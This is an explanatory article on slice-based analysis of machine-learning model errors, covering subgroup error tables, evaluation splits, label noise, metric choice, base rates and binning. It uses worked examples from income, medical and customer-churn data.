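# Slice-based analysis of a trained model's errors before retraining

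## What slice-based analysis shows that an average hides

Slice-based performance analysis measures a trained machine-learning model's errors separately for different groups of records. Developers usually sum up a model in a single figure, such as the share of cases it gets right. That figure can be good even when the model does badly for one age group or one hour of the day. To find such a group, an analyst sorts the model's errors by the values of its predictor variables (the facts the model uses to make each prediction) and compares the groups. The analyst needs only the records, the predictions and the true answers, not access to the model's inner workings.

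A classifier is a model that sorts records into categories. A hospital might use one to separate patients who are likely to return within 30 days from those who are not. The model learns from training records that each have a label, which is the record's true category. Developers then run it on an evaluation set, a collection of labelled records that they did not use for training, and compare each prediction with the label. Each record gets a loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was. In the simplest scheme, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the mean loss is the error rate.

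A slice is any set of records that meet one or more conditions. A segment is a slice with one condition, which is a value or range of values of a single variable, such as age 25 to 34. "Women aged 25 to 34" is an intersection slice because it has two conditions. A slice's support is the number or share of records in it.

An error rate of 15% in a slice means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is with the slice's counterpart, all the records outside it. *Slice Finder*, a short paper by Chung, Kraska and colleagues from February 2018, also allows comparison with the same slice under a second model or in a second dataset.

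### Why a weak group barely moves the average

Suppose an analyst divides an evaluation set of n records into groups that do not overlap and that together cover everything, such as the segments of one variable. Group 1 has n₁ records and a mean loss of L₁, group 2 has n₂ records and a mean loss of L₂, and so on up to group k. The losses in group 1 add up to n₁ × L₁. Adding the totals of all the groups and dividing by n gives the overall loss:

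L = (n₁/n) × L₁ + (n₂/n) × L₂ + … + (nₖ/n) × Lₖ

The overall loss is thus the mean of the group losses, weighted by size. For one slice and its counterpart the formula takes a handier form, in which w is the slice's share of the records:

L = L(counterpart) + w × [L(slice) − L(counterpart)]

A weak slice raises the overall error rate only by its share of the records multiplied by the gap between its error rate and that of the other records. Suppose a model is wrong half the time on a slice with 2% of the records and 9.2% of the time on the rest. Its overall error rate is 10%. Reducing the slice's error rate to 9.2% would lower the overall rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to ordinary variation between versions of a model.

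Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the extreme case. Of 100 records, 90 belong to group A and 10 to group B. A system that is right on every record in A and wrong on every record in B is 90% accurate overall.

The identity holds for any measure that is the mean of a value computed for each record. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues call such measures decomposable in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025). The error rate is decomposable, but the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive records above negative ones, is not. The AUC depends on pairs of records that may belong to different groups.

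### An example: predicting income

The best-known illustration uses *Adult* (1996), a public dataset from the University of California, Irvine, with 48,842 records and 14 variables from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and broke down its performance on about 30,000 of the records. They measured performance by log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Log loss is 0 for a perfect model and 0.693 for one that always answers "50%".

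| Slice | Records | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional specialty (occupation) | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| High-school graduates | 9,800 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The last column holds the effect size, the difference in mean loss between a slice and its counterpart, measured in standard deviations. Chung and colleagues compute it as

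effect size = √2 × [L(slice) − L(counterpart)] / √(σ²(slice) + σ²(counterpart))

where σ² is the variance of the individual losses in each set. By a rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Every effect in the table is therefore on the small side, because losses differ a great deal from person to person within each slice.

The overall loss of 0.35 in the first row would satisfy many developers on its own, because it is about half the loss of a model that always answers "50%". The next two rows split the same people by sex. The loss is nearly twice as high for men (0.41) as for women (0.22), and weighting these losses by 20,000 and 10,000 people gives the overall 0.35. Men and women are each other's counterparts, so the formula should give them exactly opposite effect sizes. The published effect sizes differ in magnitude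 in the last digit, but this doesn't affect the interpretation.

The row for professional occupations shows a higher loss than the men's, at 0.45, but a smaller effect size, because effect size depends on how the slice compares with everyone outside it. Men are compared with women, for whom the loss is very low, and the gap is 0.19. Professionals are compared with the other 26,000 people, whose mean loss works out to about 0.33, so the gap is 0.12. A slice can have a high loss and a modest effect size when the model is also mediocre for everybody else, and the analyst needs both columns to see this.

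The loss for high-school graduates is slightly below average. It rises with further education, to 0.44, 0.49 and then 0.56 for people with doctorates. The doctorate figure is closer to the "50%" model's 0.693 than to the overall 0.35, but it is the least certain in the table because it comes from only 400 people. They make up 1.3% of the records, so if the model had done as well on them as on the average person, the overall loss would have fallen by less than 0.003.

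The low losses in the table come largely from how easy it is to predict whether people in some groups earn more than $50,000, so they don't show that the model is especially good at judging women. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) went back to the original survey and found that in 1994 an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the United States as a whole but at the 89th among women. A rule that answered "below $50,000" for every woman would therefore be right about nine times in ten. The paper's logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, reached 92.7% accuracy on women, only a few points better than that rule, against 85% overall. For Black people, among whom $50,000 was at the 88th percentile, it reached 91.4%. Graduates' incomes probably fall more evenly on both sides of $50,000, which would make them harder for any model to classify.

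Pfohl and colleagues show that when the data differ between groups, even the best possible predictor will usually score better on some groups than on others. A gap in scores is a good reason to investigate, but the task, rather than the model, may explain it.

### Why the analysis comes before retraining

Retraining means fitting the model again, typically with more data, other variables or a different algorithm. A developer who knows only the overall error has to guess which of these to change. Finding a slice where the model performs poorly narrows the options and sometimes reveals the fault itself.

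*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Results using Data Cube Analysis* (Kahng, Fang and Chau, 2016) presents an invented case using real advertising logs from the Chinese search engine soso.com. An engineer named Jane has a model that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. She sees that it is clearly less accurate for the segment "user_age_group = 0" than for the other age groups. She then finds that her code records a missing age as 0 and treats the age codes as quantities, as if users of unknown age were the youngest. Adding more data of the same kind would have repeated the mistake. Treating the codes as separate categories fixes it. A later model does much better on the segment, but Jane has by then also added variables and switched from boosted trees to logistic regression, so the recoding alone may not explain the gain.

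The analysis also provides a baseline for judging the new model. The change in overall error is a weighted mean of the changes in the groups, so overall error can fall while error in some groups rises. For example, retraining could lower the overall error rate from 10% to 9% while the rate in a slice with 5% of the records rises from 10% to 20%, if the rate elsewhere drops to about 8.4%. *Basics of Disaggregated Analysis*, from the model-comparison tool Responsible AI Tracker, warns that an update that helps overall can introduce failures for some groups, and that users who relied on the old behaviour lose trust.

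To compare the old and new models, Chung and colleagues subtract the old model's loss from the new model's on each record, then look for slices where the difference is high. This works only if the team still has the old model's results on the same records, which is a practical reason to do the first analysis before retraining.

### From named variables to automatic search

In the early tools, the user chooses which subsets to examine. Kahng and colleagues built one of these tools, MLCube, in which an engineer defines subsets by conditions on the variables and the program computes accuracy and other statistics for each. Two years later, in *Introducing TensorFlow Model Analysis*, Mewald (2018) announced Google's open-source library for the same job. The developer names a column, and the library computes the chosen metrics for each of its values. Mewald demonstrates it on a model that predicts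 how generously taxi riders tip. The user hides slices with fewer than 100 records, sorts the rest by AUC and finds that the model performs poorly on trips that start between 2 and 3 a.m. The developer must then find out whether that weakness is to be expected or needs fixing.

Tools of this kind work well for someone who already suspects the right variable. Chung and colleagues argue that practitioners often don't, even after a long time with the data, and that there are far too many possible slices to check by hand. Their system, Slice Finder, therefore searches automatically for large slices that can be described in a few conditions and where the model's loss is higher than on the rest of the data by more than chance would explain.

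Such a search still depends on recorded variables, and for images and text the useful ones are often missing. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of language models, describes how later methods such as Domino avoid this problem by grouping records with similar internal representations in a model. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) extends interactive slicing to leaderboards, the public rankings of language models, so that users can compare many models by their own priorities.

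Automatic search tools have developed faster than data scientists have adopted them. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025), in *Divisi*, interviewed three data scientists with long experience of subgroup analysis, and all three still relied mainly on prior knowledge and improvised charts. Three people are a very small sample, but specialists like these are the most likely to have taken up automatic search.

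Fairness researchers call much the same practice disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) credits Barocas and colleagues with the term, but *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) already listed it among its keywords. The idea came from outside computing. Mitchell and colleagues recount that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug companies to break down clinical-trial results by characteristics such as age, race and gender.

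The two traditions differ mainly in how they pick their groups. A fairness evaluation starts from groups that matter socially or legally, whereas a search for weak slices can use any variable that separates high losses from low ones, including the hour of a taxi ride. Fairness researchers also saw early that a segment's score is itself an average. Mitchell and colleagues recall a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges noted that the company employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so counting employees by sex and by race separately did not show how the company treated Black women.

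Barocas and colleagues deliberately avoid the word "audit", which in other industries means an official examination with agreed roles and a review of procedures as well as results. Among engineers it often has a looser sense, a systematic check that a team may carry out on its own model. A slice audit in that looser sense goes through these steps:

1. Choose the evaluation set and the loss, and set aside a confirmation set, labelled records that stay out of the search for weak slices.
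2. Cut each variable into segments and compute the error and support of each.
3. Search combinations of variables for weak intersection slices.
4. Work out how precise the error figure for each weak slice is.
5. Test the weak slices on the confirmation set, allowing for how many slices the search covered.
6. Untangle slices that overlap, and look for weak groups that no recorded variable describes.
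7. Look for the cause of each remaining gap and decide whether retraining would close it.
8. After any retraining, compare the new model with the old one slice by slice.

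## Choosing the evaluation data and the error measure

Training adjusts a model to fit its training records, so its errors on those records understate its errors on new ones. Breaking down the training errors by group can also miss a weak group completely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard neural networks on three tasks in which a misleading cue works for most records and fails for a few. In one task, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The network classified the training photographs perfectly in every group, but on new photographs its accuracy was 97.3% on average and only 60.0% in its worst group. The other two tasks were to identify hair colour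 in celebrity portraits and the logical relation between two sentences. In both, accuracy in the worst group was at least 99.9% in training, but on new data it fell to 41.1% for the portraits and 65.7% for the sentence pairs.

### An evaluation set and a confirmation set

The audit needs labelled records that played no part in building the model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count records as development data if a team used them to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, even if the model never trained on them.

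The analyst then divides the remaining records into an evaluation set and a confirmation set, searches for weak slices in the first, and does not look at the second until the search is over. A search through hundreds of slices selects those with the highest measured error, and some of them rank high by chance. Their error on the evaluation set is therefore too high on average, and only fresh records can correct the estimate. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), whose paper *meval* describes a software toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance across patient groups, warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. A confirmation set avoids this problem only the first time it is used. If the analyst revises the slices after seeing those results and tests them on the same set again, that set has become part of the search.

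How to divide the records depends on the smallest slice that matters. Suppose a team has 20,000 labelled records and cares about slices as small as 1% of the total. An even split puts about 100 records from a slice that size in each set. A 90/10 split leaves only about 20 for confirmation, so a single mistake changes the slice's error rate by about five percentage points.

### Keeping one person's records together

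A random split by record assumes that the records are independent, which isn't true when one person contributes several. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect using 195 voice recordings from 32 people and a model that separated Parkinson's patients from healthy speakers. The model's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.892 when one person's recordings could fall on both sides of the split and 0.780 when they all stayed on one side. The two runs also weighted the classes differently, which may explain part of the drop.

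A second comparison, which predicted symptom severity from 5,875 recordings of 42 patients, changed only the split. R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, fell from 0.105 to −0.037 when no patient appeared in both the training and test data. A negative value means that predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate, so all of the model's apparent skill had come from that overlap.

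Public benchmarks can have this flaw too. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 of the 1,600 test images in a brain-tumour benchmark to their original source. Of these, 192 had another image of the same patient in the training data.

Such leakage also distorts comparisons between slices. *Refnd* (2026), a study of peptides (short chains of amino acids), sorted the test records of a random split by their similarity to the nearest training record. A neural network's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.729 for peptides with a close match in the training data and at 0.498 for the rest. In the same way, a model could look strong on long-standing customers with many records each and weak on new customers.

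The right unit for the split is whatever will be new when the model is in use, as Baygin and colleagues put it. All records from one patient should stay on the same side of the split if the model will be used on new patients, and all records from one hospital should if it will be used at new hospitals. The same rule applies to splitting the evaluation set from the confirmation set. If one person has 40 badly predicted records and 20 are in each set, those records can make the same slice look weak in both.

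The source of the data also matters when the analyst compares groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models that detect findings in chest X-rays. AUROC differed significantly between race groups in 40 models when patients from all hospitals were pooled, but in none when each of the two hospitals that recorded race was analyzed separately. The racial mix differed between these two hospitals, so the pooled gap may partly have been a gap between hospitals, although a gap is also harder to detect in the smaller samples from single hospitals.

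### When the label is wrong

An evaluation counts a prediction as an error when it disagrees with the label, but the label may be wrong. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) tested a model that picks out the teacher's speech. An annotator who saw neither the model's output nor the transcript relabelled a sample of clips. Against the new labels, the model's F1, a score that combines missed speech and false alarms, rose from 0.84 to 0.94, so roughly two thirds of the counted error came from the original labels. This estimate depends on one annotator's judgement.

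If labels are worse in one segment than elsewhere, that segment can look weak when the model is right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect:

measured accuracy = s × θ + α × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true accuracy, s is the chance that a right answer counts as right, and α is the chance that a wrong answer counts as right. Suppose a two-category model is right on 95% of the records in each of two segments. The first segment's labels are all correct, but a random 10% of the second segment's labels are wrong. For the second segment, s is 0.9 and α is 0.1, so the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. The model's error rate there appears to be 14%, nearly three times the true 5%, and retraining would not remove the difference.

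Label errors are not always random. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalysed data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that under some plausible patterns of label error, the true gap in error rates between racial groups could run in the opposite direction to the observed one. A model can also learn the errors in its training labels. If the evaluation labels contain the same errors, the model's wrong predictions count as correct and its performance on the segment looks better than it is. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) points out that after a team cleans the training labels, the improved model's correct predictions can still count as mistakes against the old test labels.

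Label errors in the evaluation data especially affect results for small groups. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, kept each model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. In every dataset, the measured calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. Labels in both groups were equally likely to be flipped, so the difference may partly reflect the instability of any figure calculated from few records.

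The practical check is to relabel a random sample from the suspect segment and another from its counterpart, using annotators who can't see the predictions. The samples should include records that the model apparently got right, because rechecking only the apparent errors can raise the model's score but never lower it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a way to detect concentrated label errors without clean labels, from where predictions and annotations disagree. The method becomes less sensitive when the model has learned the errors, so a small set of clean labels is still useful.

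### What each measure asks

Most classifiers give each record a probability, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The evaluation covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and treated any probability of 10% or more as a yes. ADNEX missed 20 of the 434 malignant tumours, a false negative rate of 4.6%. It flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones, a false positive rate of 35.7%. Of the 578 tumours it flagged, 414 were malignant, a precision of 71.6%.

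The overall error rate of 20.6% gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessarily extensive operation. The 10% threshold, however, reflects a judgement that up to nine such operations are acceptable for each cancer treated. A team that shares this judgement would look first for slices with a high false negative rate.

Each measure has its own denominator. The last column of the table below shows how much data each would be calculated from in a segment of 500 records with 10 positives.

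| Measure | What it asks | Denominator | Data in the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | How often is the model wrong? | All records | 500 |
| Log loss | How little probability did the model give to the true answer? | All records | 500 |
| False positive rate | How often does the model flag a negative record? | Negative records | 490 |
| False negative rate | How often does the model miss a positive record? | Positive records | 10 |
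| Precision | How often is a flagged record positive? | Flagged records | Depends on the model |
| AUROC | How often does a positive record score above a negative one? | Pairs of one positive and one negative | 4,900 pairs |
| Calibration error | How far are predicted probabilities from observed frequencies? | All records, grouped by predicted probability | 500, or 50 in each of ten groups |
| Squared error | How far is a predicted quantity from the true one? | All records | 500 |

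The false negative rate is computed from only 10 positive records, so one more miss raises it by ten percentage points. The AUROC is computed from 4,900 pairs, but each positive record appears in 490 of them, so one unusual patient can move the AUROC by as much as 0.1.

Log loss suits the search for weak slices because it gives every record a value and needs no threshold. It is also what Van Calster and colleagues call proper, meaning that on average no set of probabilities scores better than the true ones. Accuracy at a 10% threshold is not proper. ADNEX's probabilities were too low for these women, and when the researchers corrected them, log loss improved but accuracy fell. Log loss is hard to translate into consequences, so an analyst who uses it to find a weak slice will usually also want the false positive and false negative rates.

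### How base rates change the figures

Two groups can have the same false positive and false negative rates but different accuracy and precision. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 records, and the model misses 20% of the positives and flags 10% of the negatives in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 10% |
| Positives found | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
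| Negatives flagged | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Precision | 400 of 450 = 89% | 80 of 170 = 47% |

Accuracy favours group B and precision favours group A by a wide margin. The error rate mixes the two kinds of mistake in proportions that the base rate sets:

error rate = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

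Group B has a lower error rate because it has more negatives, on which the model makes mistakes less often. But the model also raises 90 false alarms on those 900 negatives, more than the 80 positives it finds. Sutariya and Petersen therefore advise against comparing groups on F1 or on the area under the precision-recall curve, both of which, unlike AUROC, depend on the base rate.

Log loss also depends on the base rate, which explains nearly all of the low loss for women in the *Adult* income data. Predicting 11% for every woman, the share of women with high incomes, would give a log loss of about 0.35. Predicting the overall share of 24% for everyone would give about 0.55. The model's losses, 0.22 for women and 0.35 overall, are each a little over a third below the corresponding baseline.

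### Calibration error and squared error

Calibration error depends on how many records a group has. An analyst typically sorts the records into bins by predicted probability and takes the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the observed share of positives in each bin, then averages these differences, weighted by bin size. Chance moves each observed share up or down a little, and because the differences are absolute, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling out.

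*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows how small samples inflate measured calibration error, using a model of deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. On a smoothed version of the measure, the model had an average calibration error of 13.0 per thousand on samples of 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand on samples of 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 on samples of 500. The paper's best correction reduced the 500-patient figure to 6.7.

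A model can therefore look worse calibrated on a small segment than on a large one. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found significant differences on most calibration measures between a full set of light-skin images and a smaller sample of it. The bias matters less when the model is badly calibrated overall. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a language model's calibration error averaged 0.263 on 50 records and 0.240 on 500. To guard against the bias, an evaluator can compare the small segment with random samples of the same size from the large one.

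For regression, where the model predicts a quantity, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, which gives large mistakes great weight. If a model is typically 10% off on house prices, its squared error is 100 times as high for homes worth $1,000,000 as for homes worth $100,000, so a search for high-error segments would always flag expensive homes. Measuring errors as percentages avoids this. Squared error also includes variation in the outcome that no model could predict from the recorded variables, and this variation may differ between segments. The average signed error is also useful because it shows whether predictions for a segment are generally too high or too low.

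### Two case studies: skin lesions and chest X-rays

Sutariya and Petersen tried their toolbox on two medical models, and in both cases the choice of measure changed the conclusion. The first model classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. They held back 20% of the images for evaluation and kept all images of each lesion in the same set, though different lesions from one patient could still appear in both sets. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but AUROC did not. The differences in accuracy appeared to follow the groups' base rates, as in the invented example above. An analyst who looked only at accuracy might have started retraining the model because cancer was more common in some groups than in others.

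The second model classified chest X-rays. The researchers kept one X-ray per patient and built a test set of 1,757, drawing up to 35 positive examples of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups. For the label "No finding", a false positive is an abnormal X-ray classified as clear. Specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) for this label differed significantly by race, but AUROC again did not.

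This pattern points to the shared decision threshold. If the model's scores rose by 0.1 for everyone in one group, the order of patients within the group would stay the same, and so would its AUROC. But more scores would pass the threshold, producing more false positives and fewer false negatives. The researchers' curves for Black and white patients fit this explanation because they were similar overall, but the single threshold put the two groups at different points along them.

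Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. In one hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the 117 models, and the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other hospital, the difference was significant in 54 models, and the median gap was 6. The group with fewer false alarms often had more missed findings, so reporting either rate alone would be misleading. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the models typically raised 13 false alarms per 100 such X-rays for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 for white patients, but they detected only 50% of the findings in Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% in white patients.

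These results don't prove that the models ranked patients equally well in every group. In the first hospital, a typical AUROC gap had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, and the median observed gap was 0.06. Within hospitals, AUROC did differ significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. Changing the threshold can rebalance false alarms and misses within a group, but it can't improve the ranking.

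Label errors can lead to a poor choice of threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied a classifier of breast density in mammograms after introducing label errors into one group at a time. When the errors affected the largest group and the threshold was chosen on the faulty labels, the share of that group's positives that the classifier found fell to 51.8%. The share fell only slightly when the threshold was chosen on clean labels.

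### When equal performance is the wrong expectation

Suppose every patient has either a 10% or a 50% risk of an illness, and a model gives each patient's risk exactly. The best yes-or-no prediction for the low-risk patients is "healthy", which is wrong 10% of the time. For the others, either answer is wrong half the time. In a group where nine in ten patients are low-risk, the error rate is 14%. In a group split equally between the two risk levels, it is 30%. No model with the same information could achieve a lower error rate for either group, so more training data would not close the gap.

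Pfohl and colleagues call this situation covariate shift, meaning that the groups have different mixes of predictor values but the same values lead to the same outcomes. They contrast it with label shift, where the groups have different base rates but positive cases look alike in both groups, as do negative cases. Under label shift, a model that doesn't use group membership will have equal false positive and false negative rates in both groups but usually unequal accuracy and precision, as in groups A and B. A model that does use group membership can predict more accurately, but these rates will generally differ between the groups, so requiring them to be equal would reduce accuracy. The argument depends on the data representing the people the model will serve and on accurate prediction being in each group's interest.

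To see how much of a gap comes from the mix of cases, the researchers reweight the whole population to match the group's mix and compare the group with the reweighted population. In the example, a population reweighted to half low-risk patients also has an error rate of 30%, so the gap disappears. They applied the method to racial and ethnic groups in US census data. Differences in the predictor variables explained much of the variation in performance at predicting income, but generally not at predicting who had public health insurance. On the insurance task, adding group membership to the predictors improved performance for nearly every group.

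A reweighted comparison cannot show whether a group is hard to predict or the model fits it poorly. If the model gave 50%-risk patients very inaccurate probabilities in every group, the reweighted gap would still be zero, although the group with more of those patients would suffer most. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the reweighted comparison alongside the ordinary one rather than replacing it.

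## Cutting each variable into segments and reading the error table

The analyst first segments the evaluation set by one variable at a time, such as occupation or age band, using a table with one row per record and a column for the record's loss. For each segment, the analyst calculates the number of records, the error rate, an interval around that rate, and the segment's share of all the model's errors. The interval is a range of true error rates consistent with the sample, and it widens as the segment shrinks.

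A segment's error rate is the mean of its loss column, and its share of errors is its total loss divided by the total loss for all records. Both calculations also work for log loss and squared error. For a false negative rate, the segment's record count should include only positive records.

A chart makes the table easier to read, but an ordinary bar chart draws a segment of 40 records as wide as one of 4,000. Each bar's width can instead be proportional to its number of records, so that its height shows the error rate and its area is proportional to the number of errors. Readers can then see when a wide bar only slightly above the average accounts for more errors than a tall, thin one. A horizontal line can mark the overall error rate, and a whisker on each bar can show the interval.

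### Error rate and share of errors

A segment's share of all errors depends on its size as well as its error rate:

share of all errors = share of records × (segment's error rate / overall error rate)

The two measures can therefore rank segments in opposite orders. In *FreaAI*, Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021) trained a random forest on the *Adult* income data and searched its errors on 14,653 test records for weak slices. The table shows four of the segments they found, with shares calculated from their counts and accuracies.

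| Segment | Records | Share of records | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain 3,942 to 4,934 | 122 | 0.8% | 31.2% | 1.8% |
| Relationship code 5 | 692 | 4.7% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Education code 10 | 174 | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Age 33 to 64 | 8,538 | 58.3% | 20.3% | 80% |
| All records | 14,653 | 100% | 14.8% | 100% |

The segments come from different variables and overlap, so their shares don't add up to 100%. The capital-gain segment has the highest error rate and the smallest share of errors. If the model made no mistakes there, its overall error rate would fall only from 14.8% to 14.5%. The age segment has the lowest error rate of the four but contains about four fifths of the errors.

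A segment's share of the errors is informative only when compared with its share of the records. The segment of ages 33 to 64 has 58% of the records, so it would have 58% of the errors if the model did equally well everywhere, but it has 80%. The difference is larger when the segment is compared with its counterpart. The model is wrong about 7% of the time outside these ages and nearly three times as often within them.

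The number of excess errors combines a segment's size and severity. It counts the errors beyond those the segment would have at its counterpart's error rate. The age segment has about 1,125 excess errors and the capital-gain segment about 20, so a team that wants to lower the overall error rate should look first at the age segment. The capital-gain segment may matter more, even if it contains few people, when the team has promised every customer a minimum standard.

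Ackerman and colleagues suggest that the result for ages 33 to 64 probably breaks a requirement that the model work equally well at all ages. But different rates of high income may explain much of the gap. High incomes are more common in mid-career, so younger and older people are easier to classify correctly. Women in the same data are easier to classify for the same reason.

A smaller, practical problem is that the table identifies categories by code. Education code 10 is probably the doctorate, which had the highest loss of any education level in Chung and colleagues' analysis of these data, but a reader can't tell that from the number. The analyst should restore the category names before showing the table to anyone else.

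### Rare categories and missing values

Each value of a categorical variable can be its own segment unless it is too rare. A variable such as job title may have hundreds of values with a handful of records each, so one more mistake would greatly change a value's error rate. A common solution is to merge the rare values into one group. Deepchecks' *Weak Segments Performance*, which documents a check in an open-source testing package, describes this as the default, with categories below a set frequency combined into one called "Other".

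Merging makes the estimated error rate steadier but can hide a value on which the model does badly. Suppose "Other" contains 20 job titles with 15 records each, and the model is wrong on 12 of the 15 records for one title and on 28 of the remaining 285. The group's error rate is 40 out of 300, or 13%, which would attract little attention in a model with an overall rate of 10%. Merging values by meaning, for example job titles into trades or postcodes into regions, is often better because a weakness in such a group is easier to interpret. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the errors, because merging the values with the highest error rates would produce a weak segment even if the differences were pure chance.

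Missing values should form their own segment. In Kahng and colleagues' advertising example, the engineer found her coding mistake because users of unknown age formed a separate group. If the software had replaced each missing age with the median before the analysis, those users would have joined the segment containing the median. It is therefore safer to form segments from the raw values, or to keep an extra column that marks which values were missing. If the data distinguish people who declined to answer from people who never saw the question, these two groups may also need separate segments.

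### Where to cut a numeric variable

A numeric variable has no natural segments, so the analyst must choose cut-points. People often call the resulting segments bins.

Equal-width bins each span the same range, such as ten years of age. They are easy to read, but when a few values are very large, almost all records fall into the first bin. Quantile bins each hold about the same number of records, so their error rates have similar precision, but their ranges are uneven. The top tenth of incomes might run from $120,000 to several million, which would hide a weakness confined to the very rich. Quantile bins also fail when many records share one value. Most people in the *Adult* data have a capital gain of zero, so most of the quantile cut-points for that variable fall on zero. A better division puts the zeros in one segment and cuts only the positive values.

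Expert cut-points, such as the legal retirement age or the blood-pressure reading at which doctors start treatment, come from knowledge of the subject. They can match a point where people change or an organization starts treating them differently. They also stay the same from one model to the next, so the team can compare results before and after retraining.

Finally, the analyst can fit the cut-points to the errors with a decision tree, a model that repeatedly splits records in two. The tree predicts each record's loss from one variable. It tests every possible cut, keeps the one that leaves the losses within each part most alike, and repeats the process inside each part. It stops at a depth limit or when the parts would become smaller than a set minimum. This finds weak ranges that no one thought to define, but the analyst needs to check their error rates on the confirmation set.

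### A weak range that disappears in wide bins

Suppose a telephone company has a model that predicts whether a customer will cancel. The evaluation set contains 6,000 customers, 100 for each month of membership from 1 to 60, and the model is wrong about 600 of them. An introductory discount ends after about a year, and the model has no variable for the discount.

The analyst first cuts the 60 months into three bins of 20 months. Each bin has 2,000 customers and 200 errors, so the error rate is 10% in all three and membership length appears not to matter. The next table divides the first bin into four.

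| Months since joining | Customers | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 3.4% to 7.3% | 4.2% |
| 6 to 10 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 3.4% to 7.3% | 4.2% |
| 11 to 15 | 500 | 125 | 25% | 21.4% to 29.0% | 20.8% |
| 16 to 20 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 3.4% to 7.3% | 4.2% |
| 21 to 40 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 8.8% to 11.4% | 33.3% |
| 41 to 60 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 8.8% to 11.4% | 33.3% |

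The model is wrong for a quarter of the customers in months 11 to 15. The wide bin hid this by averaging those months with the ones on either side, where the model did unusually well.

The position of the cuts matters as well as their number. If the analyst keeps the five-month width but starts each bin two months earlier, the weak range is split between months 9 to 13 and months 14 to 18. Assuming errors are spread evenly within each row of the table, the measured rates become 17% and 13%. The weakness is still visible, but the worst figure drops by eight percentage points. Repeating the table with shifted cuts is an easy way to check for this effect.

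A decision tree would find the weak range without a preset segment width. Its first cut would come after month 10, where the error rate rises from 5% to 11%. Its second would come after month 15, separating the 25% segment from later months at 9.4%. A tree makes one cut at a time, and isolating a weak range in the middle of a variable takes two, so a tree limited to one cut would have missed it.

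### What splitting a segment guarantees

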